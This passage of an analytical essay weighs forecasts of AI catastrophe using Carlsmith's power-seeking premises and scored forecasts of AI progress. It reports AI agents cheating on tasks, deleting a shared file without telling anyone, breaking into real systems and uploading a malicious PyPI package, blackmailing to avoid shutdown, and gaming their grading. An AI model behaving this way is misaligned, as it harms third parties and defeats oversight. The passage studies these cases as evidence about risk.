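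This is a good use of the exercise, but the true probability could fall outside the range. Freitas-Groff picked the classes, and someone else might have added some that gave higher or lower rates. The highest prior is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class. Freitas-Groff recommends treating these numbers as a starting point and then adjusting them, which requires evidence about causes.

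### Is AI different?

A 2026 post, *But AI is Different*, argues that people worried about AI avoid choosing a reference class by claiming that no precedent applies. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the reply is that AI will be more capable and more alien. If someone says that shortages of computing power will slow AI's self-improvement, the reply is that a smarter system will find a way round them. The post calls the premise "self-sealing", since no observation can count against it, and blames it for well-informed people giving probabilities as far apart as 1% and 50%. It adds that historians still disagree about the causes of events with full archives, so predictions from pure argument should do worse.

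A comment signed by Luci, an AI agent, replied that forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out of one, so the argument supports wide uncertainty rather than calm. Another reader thought history was a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television did not do that, but they had no obvious mechanism for doing it, and AI does.

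The post is right that "AI is different" explains nothing on its own. But the premise is immune to evidence only if people leave it vague. The post's example was that current systems showed no sign of improving themselves, and evidence bearing on that claim soon appeared. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026 mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

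Specific differences between AI and a reference class can be tested, and they need not favour the pessimists. Developers can copy an AI system onto thousands of machines within hours, far faster than any species can reproduce. They can also run it in a sealed test environment, change its behaviour and delete it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans.

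## How well the mechanistic case for AI catastrophe has been tested

Comparisons with species, inventions and asteroids give such different priors for AI catastrophe that a forecaster needs evidence about causes to choose between them. In the main causal argument, developers build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, some of which will differ from the ones the developers intended. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems will seek it, and people may fail to stop them in time. Since 2025, researchers have learned a good deal about the early steps in this argument but almost nothing about the last ones.

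### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Direct but incomplete |
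| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Direct |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | From weaker systems only |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | From weaker systems only, on a tiny scale |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | None |
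| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, and partly a question of values |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is 0.051, or about 5%. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, so it need not kill everyone. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith separates this danger from ordinary accidents, such as those that leave radioactive debris that is hard to clean up, because a capable system that wanted to keep its power would actively work against the people trying to take it away.

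Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed Carlsmith's argument and put the risk above 77%. He gave 85% to the systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to their goals being hard to control, and 95% to catastrophe given both. If such systems become feasible, the chance of catastrophe is 8% on Carlsmith's estimates and 90% on Soares's, so they disagree almost entirely about the steps after feasibility. Soares expected companies and governments to respond so badly to warnings that they would fail even if the technical problem were not very hard.

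### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals, so the system ends up with whatever drives happened to produce good scores. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise want strange things, and could get more of them if humans were out of the way.

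They also think developers will get only one attempt. A safety method that works on systems too weak to take over must also work the first time developers use it on a system that could, because nobody would be able to learn from a failure there.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no chain of probabilities. They compare their forecast to predicting that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, which anyone can do without knowing the moves. But that prediction is easy partly because people have lost to chess programs countless times. Superintelligence has no such record, so their confidence has to come from the causal links in their argument, above all the claim that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over. That claim also weakens their own evidence, because if good behaviour in today's systems is little guide to how a superintelligence would act, bad behaviour is also a weaker guide than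 it seems.

### Capability and incentives

Carlsmith's first two premises have held up best. Companies now sell AI systems that plan and act on their own for hours. It is less clear whether any system can beat the best humans at strategy and persuasion as well as at engineering, but Carlsmith's 65% estimate that such systems will be feasible by 2070 now looks low beside recent forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's.

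Treating both premises as certain raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to 9.9%, and more capable AI can't raise it any further through them. A forecaster whose estimate is well above 10% has to argue that AI systems will have the wrong goals, that the damage will be great, or that people will fail to correct it.

### Whether training gives systems the intended goals

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the tasks people set them, but no public example of a system seeking power because its goals were wrong. Testers have since measured this exploitation in much more capable systems.

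In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gave 20 models ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

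Tests on hacking tasks gave higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. An earlier audit had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Explicit warnings and a list of forbidden behaviour cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often after a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

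These results are direct evidence that training often produces behaviour the developers did not want. They are weaker evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, which is about how hard such behaviour is to avoid. The range of cheating rates, from 0.8% to 62.8%, is somewhat encouraging on that question because companies building similar systems at about the same time got very different results. Google's rate fell from 62.8% to 8.0% between the two models above, although its Gemini 4 Hydrogen still cheated in 18.6% of runs.

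Carlsmith, however, worries about systems with bad goals that still look good enough to deploy, and a low score on a cheating test would help make a system look good. Cheating rates may turn out to be as misleading a stand-in for the outcome people care about as extra heartbeats were in the heart drug trial. Even at face value, a rate of 0.8% means cheating on 8,000 of every million tasks.

A shortcut on one task also doesn't have to come from a lasting goal. Some evidence links the two. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But people could still study and retrain those models, which fell well short of the systems in Carlsmith's first premise.

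### From a task to a search for power

The next step in the argument is the claim that power is useful for most goals, so capable systems will seek it whatever their goals are. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected in 2023 that an agent may not seek power even when it would be useful. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but he isn't going to try, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Carlsmith has since developed an account in which whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on how likely it is to succeed, how averse it is to the steps involved, and how well it could achieve its goals without one. On this view, the premise becomes more plausible as systems grow stronger and takeover gets easier, so the danger could be greater than the behaviour of weak systems suggests.

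The best evidence so far comes from an accident. During hacking exercises built by a contractor, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the real internet, although their instructions ruled out internet access. The models then broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three such incidents. The company found a fourth in August and published an assessment of the causes of the incidents in September.

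In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

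This is a small, real example of the mechanism. Nobody had given the model a goal of acquiring money, accounts or access, but it pursued all three because they were useful for its task. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless and found that the model had repeatedly dismissed good evidence that it was on the real internet.

But the example also lacks most of what the fourth premise requires. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. Each exercise involved attacking a computer, which makes the behaviour less surprising than it would be in an office assistant. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but took it to be part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic replayed the run with clues that the attack was unauthorised. The finding of no concealment covers only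 these four incidents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described separate British tests in August 2026 in which agents also took unauthorised actions online.

The incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but most of those runs never gave a model the same opportunity. When the company rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A forecaster who relied on the transcripts would conclude that such behaviour is vanishingly rare, while one who relied on the simulation would conclude that it is common whenever a model has the chance.

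Other researchers have built scenarios to provoke misconduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In 2025 they had shown that models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Resisting shutdown is close to what the argument predicts, but the researchers had designed situations that left the models few other ways to keep working. The results show that such behaviour can occur but provide little evidence of how often it will.

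In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The reassuring result on sabotage resembles the failed attempts to make the K-12 bacterium dangerous on purpose. But biologists were testing the strain that laboratories would go on using, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

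A clean test result should reassure a forecaster more if a dangerous system would often fail the test. Suppose a model with dangerous goals would commit sabotage somewhere in the tests 60% of the time, and a safe one 2% of the time. A clean result is then about 2.5 times as likely from the safe model, and it lowers a 10% probability that the model is dangerous to about 4%. If a dangerous model would nearly always behave well during tests, a clean result should barely change the forecast.

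### Failing to correct in time

Carlsmith's version of the argument accounts for the ways people respond to danger, though the argument is often criticised for leaving them out. He assigns a 40% probability to the fifth premise, which leaves a 60% chance that people contain even very damaging systems. He expects failures to grow gradually worse and thinks they could prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements. Accidents contributed to a sharp reduction in the use of nuclear power in some countries, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. He also considers a future in which humans lose some power to AI systems and share the rest.

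The Claude incidents led to a small correction of this kind. Anthropic added tests that reproduce the behaviour, tightened its requirements for contractors, and gave the evaluation group METR wide access to investigate. Newer models behaved better. The company also admitted that it had seen no warning of misconduct this serious in its pre-release tests, and that it could not find a single root cause.

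Carlsmith lists several ways that correction could still fail. Cautious developers may lose ground to reckless ones if safety is expensive, and a system might behave well for years until it has a good chance of success. People would also have little time to learn from failures if AI automated AI research and capabilities jumped. Evidence on whether AI is accelerating AI research is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly and that humans were still involved in the parts AI had begun to automate. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's work.

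All of this concerns the conditions for the fifth premise. No one has watched AI systems take power from a society, or seen a society stop them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence about catastrophes from AI. No AI incident so far has come close to the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise, so the step from there to permanent loss of power rests on argument alone. No experiment can settle the sixth premise, because it depends partly on whether a future run by AI systems could be good.

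### Whether behaviour in tests carries over

A model may act differently when the stakes are real, and a forecaster can't tell in advance whether simulated tests overstate or understate the risk. In Anthropic's simulated replications, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that they were in a simulation. They might have stopped on a real network, which would make the 30% figure too high. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems, and it mostly continued when Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

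The blackmail experiments suggest that tests can also understate how often a model would misbehave in a real situation. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the user in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

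Reports from ordinary use are a partial check. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, which a language model labelled and nobody has verified. About 17% describe destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access, so behaviour like that seen in tests does seem to occur outside them. Nearly 80% describe little or no lasting harm, and 121 (3.4%) describe severe harm. The collection can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur, because people seldom post about tasks that went well and nobody knows how many there were.

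Tests are better at showing that a link in the argument is possible than at measuring how likely it is. AI researchers are in a position like Szilard's when he had detected extra neutrons from fission but did not yet know whether a chain reaction would follow.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow is most relevant to the fourth premise, because systems that hospitals, banks and armies have not yet adopted can't easily do $1 trillion of damage. If adoption takes decades, people will also have more time to notice failures.

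The incidents weaken this reply but don't defeat it. All four happened during a developer's own tests, before any cautious institution had to trust the models. A system could also spread by breaking into computers, as Mythos 5 did through PyPI. But those break-ins affected only a handful of organisations, and entering a database is far from controlling a country's infrastructure. Slow adoption makes harm on the largest scale less likely in the near term, but it gives little protection against a system powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

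### Too many steps

Carlsmith acknowledged that a long chain of premises can drive down the final probability, as it did in Silver's forecast about Trump. His own result is also sensitive to small adjustments. Raising each of his six probabilities by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, increases the result to about 13%, while lowering each by ten points reduces it to under 2%.

To limit the problem, Carlsmith added versions of his argument with fewer premises and versions that ask whether things will go well. He also treats his total probability as a lower bound on the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI systems seeking power, since one could happen even if a premise were false. But he warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and he admits that the story feels like "a very specific way things could go".

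Critics who expect disaster apply the same objection to survival. Soares thinks survival is the outcome with many requirements. Suppose developers must learn to control AI systems' goals, every leading developer must use the method, and it must keep working as systems improve. If each requirement has a 70% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all three is 34%. This is a fair warning about framing, but it assumes that all three are necessary. Humanity could also survive if a government stopped reckless developers or if systems were fairly safe by default. Both framings should give the same answer when a forecaster lists every route, so a large gap between them suggests that one list is incomplete.

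### Bates's recalculation

Another objection accepts Carlsmith's premises but treats the probability of each as uncertain. Bates combined a range of people's estimates for each premise into many synthetic forecasts in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. About a third of the forecasts put the risk below 1%, and 7.6% put it above 35%. Bates's best estimate was their geometric mean, 1.6%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

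A smaller example shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose a catastrophe needs two links, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of holding, with even odds between them. There are four equally likely worlds:

| First link | Second link | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

In three of the four worlds, the risk is 9% or less. But the average risk across all four is 25%, the same as a forecaster would get by giving each link a 50% probability and multiplying. Uncertainty about independent links makes the risk in a typical world lower than the average risk, without lowering the overall probability.

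Readers criticised Bates's headline figure of 1.6% because it is not the average of the probabilities. Someone who does not know which world they are in should use the average, for the same reason that applies to rival models. In Bates's own distribution, a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35% contributes at least about 2.7% to the average, so the average would be above 1.6% even if every other forecast were zero.

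The calculation may also miss correlations between the links. If the two links in the example were equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the average risk would be 41% instead of 25%. People who think AI goals are hard to control may also expect governments to respond poorly, and a forecast that combines one person's answer to the first question with another's answer to the second loses that correlation.

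The other main criticism is that Bates varied the numbers in Carlsmith's model but kept its structure fixed. If catastrophe can happen by routes outside the six premises, the total is too low. Bates agreed that the broader risk from AI was higher than 1.6%, but replied that a model with more routes could even lower the particular risk being estimated, for example by making deliberate misuse of AI more likely than a loss of control.

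Bates's distribution can still help researchers decide what to study. In the two-link example, showing that one link has only a 10% chance would cut the average risk from 25% to 5%, while showing that it has a 90% chance would raise it to 45%. For Carlsmith's argument, results on the third, fourth and fifth premises could change the total most, since these are where people disagree most and current systems provide the least direct evidence.

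## How the methods have done at forecasting AI, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but many forecasts of AI's abilities and earnings can now be checked. Some forecasters started from base rates, some built causal models, and others extended trend lines.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. Many of its 172 questions were about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, including four about AI's performance on tests. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of those four.

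| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so the evidence is closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. If the outcomes had been independent, the ratio would have been about 65.

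Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

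Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule. The questions somewhat favored the rules, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Nobody in the tournament had to use base rates or causal arguments, so it compared people rather than methods.

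### Faster than the panel expected

The institute has since set up a larger and more frequent exercise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters and the public.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved 5 of 15 problems, so luck may explain part of the jump.

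In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

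Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a panel member, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists predicted lower scores. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

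The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution in 2026 at 5% that summer.

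Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Among the groups Todd compared, it was mostly the leaders of AI companies who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

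This scoring probably exaggerates how much people underestimated AI progress. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030, fast progress can prove them wrong in 2026, but slow progress can't until 2030. The early results therefore include few forecasts that overestimated progress.

One group did much better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on a coding test, where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on a hacking test, where it was 82%. They did worse on questions about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of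 Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the actual share.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters can now check each step of Cotra's 2020 model. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need by averaging several guesses based on biology. One used the human brain, and another used all the computation that animal nervous systems had performed during evolution. The central forecast was the 2050s.

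Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra's model got its strangest parts right. AI did improve mainly because companies built giant data centres, and spending grew about as fast as Cotra expected. The large error was in algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation developers need each year for the same result. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later put it at 200%.

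To see roughly how much this mattered, suppose a transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computation available in 2020, counting both extra hardware and better algorithms.

| Assumed growth in effective computation | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| 8.3 times a year, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13 |
| 10.7 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated | 12 |

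Cotra had taken the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress on a transformative AI might be slower. But matching an old program on an old test is easy compared with improving the best systems, where researchers had far more left to discover. So a largely sound causal model went wrong because one of its inputs came from a poorly chosen reference class. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress estimate.

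Davidson's 2023 extension of the model gives a date of about 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's figures. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success because it agrees with current opinion, but that agreement doesn't show that the forecast was right. A critical reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle whether her estimate was wrong until someone builds AGI.

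The model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones that forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in an earlier critique that it treated key inputs, including algorithmic progress, as single values rather than ranges. A range for algorithmic progress wide enough to include 200% a year would have given much more weight to early dates, even with its midpoint still at 30%.

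### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and so speed up its own development. The scenario draws on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

They have since graded their own predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75%, a development that takes a year in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. The scenario showed their most likely outcome, but they expected a longer wait on average, so a somewhat slower pace is roughly what they had forecast.

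The group graded its own scenario, which is weaker evidence than scoring by outsiders. It chose which measures to include, dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and revised its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began. But Todd also considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, and one of its errors was an underestimate. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

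The scenario's least accurate predictions were about how people and governments would react. The survey the group chose shows no rise in public concern about AI, and China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. These errors matter more for forecasting harm than errors in predicting test scores, because harm depends heavily on how societies respond.

The group's causal model then missed a development it was meant to predict. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. METR's estimate is rough. METR put the total speed-up at about 2 times,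 would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. The model probably predicted too slow a speed-up, but measurement error may explain some of the gap.

### Did trend lines win?

In the tournament, trend extrapolation did at least as well as superforecasters and experts, and it had already beaten experts at forecasting energy costs. In Epoch AI's survey, several people who underestimated AI scores on the hacking test had reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending its recent scores, which also gives some support to extrapolation.

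But a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025, extending the slower trend from before 2024 would have underestimated AI's progress, while extending the new one would have worked well. Many of the 421 respondents made the same mistake when forecasting revenue, extending growth of two to three times a year when the companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Causal reasoning can help with that choice. Cotra identified a series worth extending by arguing that computation drives progress, and that series has held up. A causal check can also catch impossible answers. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, although that was roughly the highest score its tasks allowed. A trend line also cannot show in advance that its cause is about to change. If AI is now speeding up AI research, extending the past rate will give dates that are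 too late.

Trend extrapolation has therefore done best at forecasting measured quantities over a year or two. The other two methods did worse, though neither had a clean test. Superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, were the most surprised by AI's progress. The causal models included the right drivers but forecast progress that was too slow when they relied on a bad input. Trend extrapolation can't be used to forecast catastrophe, because there is no data series to extend.

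### Forecasts of catastrophe

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that months of argument in the tournament did little to bring the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters closer together. The experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

In May and June 2026 the panel considered a broader event, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

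The Forecasting Research Institute later put similar questions to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median answer of four leading models in September.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
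| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models gave probabilities two to three times as high as the experts' for 2050 and 2100, but the models disagreed with each other, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

It is unclear how much weight the automated figures deserve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on the institute's own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that the resolved questions are mostly short-range with plenty of data, and that superforecasters are still almost 50% more accurate on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about short-range questions is sound. Alexander adds that AI forecasters have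 underestimated AI progress just as people have. The models also search the web for each question and can find human estimates there, so their answers are not an independent check on the experts.

Some of the widest differences between surveys come from how they define catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. Those probabilities are far higher than the panel's 0.3% by 2030, but the Queensland study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy as catastrophic. Losses of $100 billion are far more likely than the deaths of 800 million people.

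### Why being right about capability says little about harm

The tournament provides little evidence that forecasters who were right about AI's abilities are more credible about its dangers. Correlations between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is not strong evidence against a link, because only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI. Someone who was right about AI but wrong about hydrogen would have had a middling score.

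Even giving the experts full credit for their forecasts on the AI questions would raise the estimate of extinction risk only modestly. Suppose a forecaster starts by weighting the tournament's two groups equally, so that the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% average to 1.7%. On average, the experts gave the AI outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the forecaster used that ratio directly to reweight the extinction estimates, the experts would get 72% of the weight and the combined estimate would rise to 2.3%. It could not exceed the experts' own 3%, however strongly the evidence favoured them.

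A better reason to revise the risk is that faster progress may be more dangerous. The panel's experts gave a catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress, because rapid progress leaves people less time to adapt. Someone who shares their views but is now convinced that progress will be rapid should move from the overall 2% towards 5%. But this revision depends on the experts' judgment of how dangerous rapid progress is, which can't be checked with results on maths tests.

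In their 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg and colleagues also had the concerned and sceptical forecasters search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and were likely to shift their views on AI risk the most. The forecasters expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The sceptics already thought AI would probably surpass humans at most valuable work by 2100, so further progress would partly confirm their view. It would still count against them on timing, because their low risk estimate for this century relied on the world changing slowly.

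Rapid progress is also consistent with developers either learning or failing to control powerful systems. Suppose a forecaster gives the next generation of AI a 90% chance of being highly capable, whether or not its goals are safe. Observing high capability then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the probability that the goals are unsafe. Evidence about the goals has to come from other sources, such as the tests of cheating and unauthorised access described earlier.

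Smaller AI disasters may eventually provide a better test of the methods. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. People who forecast how often these events occur, and how well governments contain them, would then have a track record in forecasting harm. Applying that record to an event that kills 10% of humanity would still require a large extrapolation.
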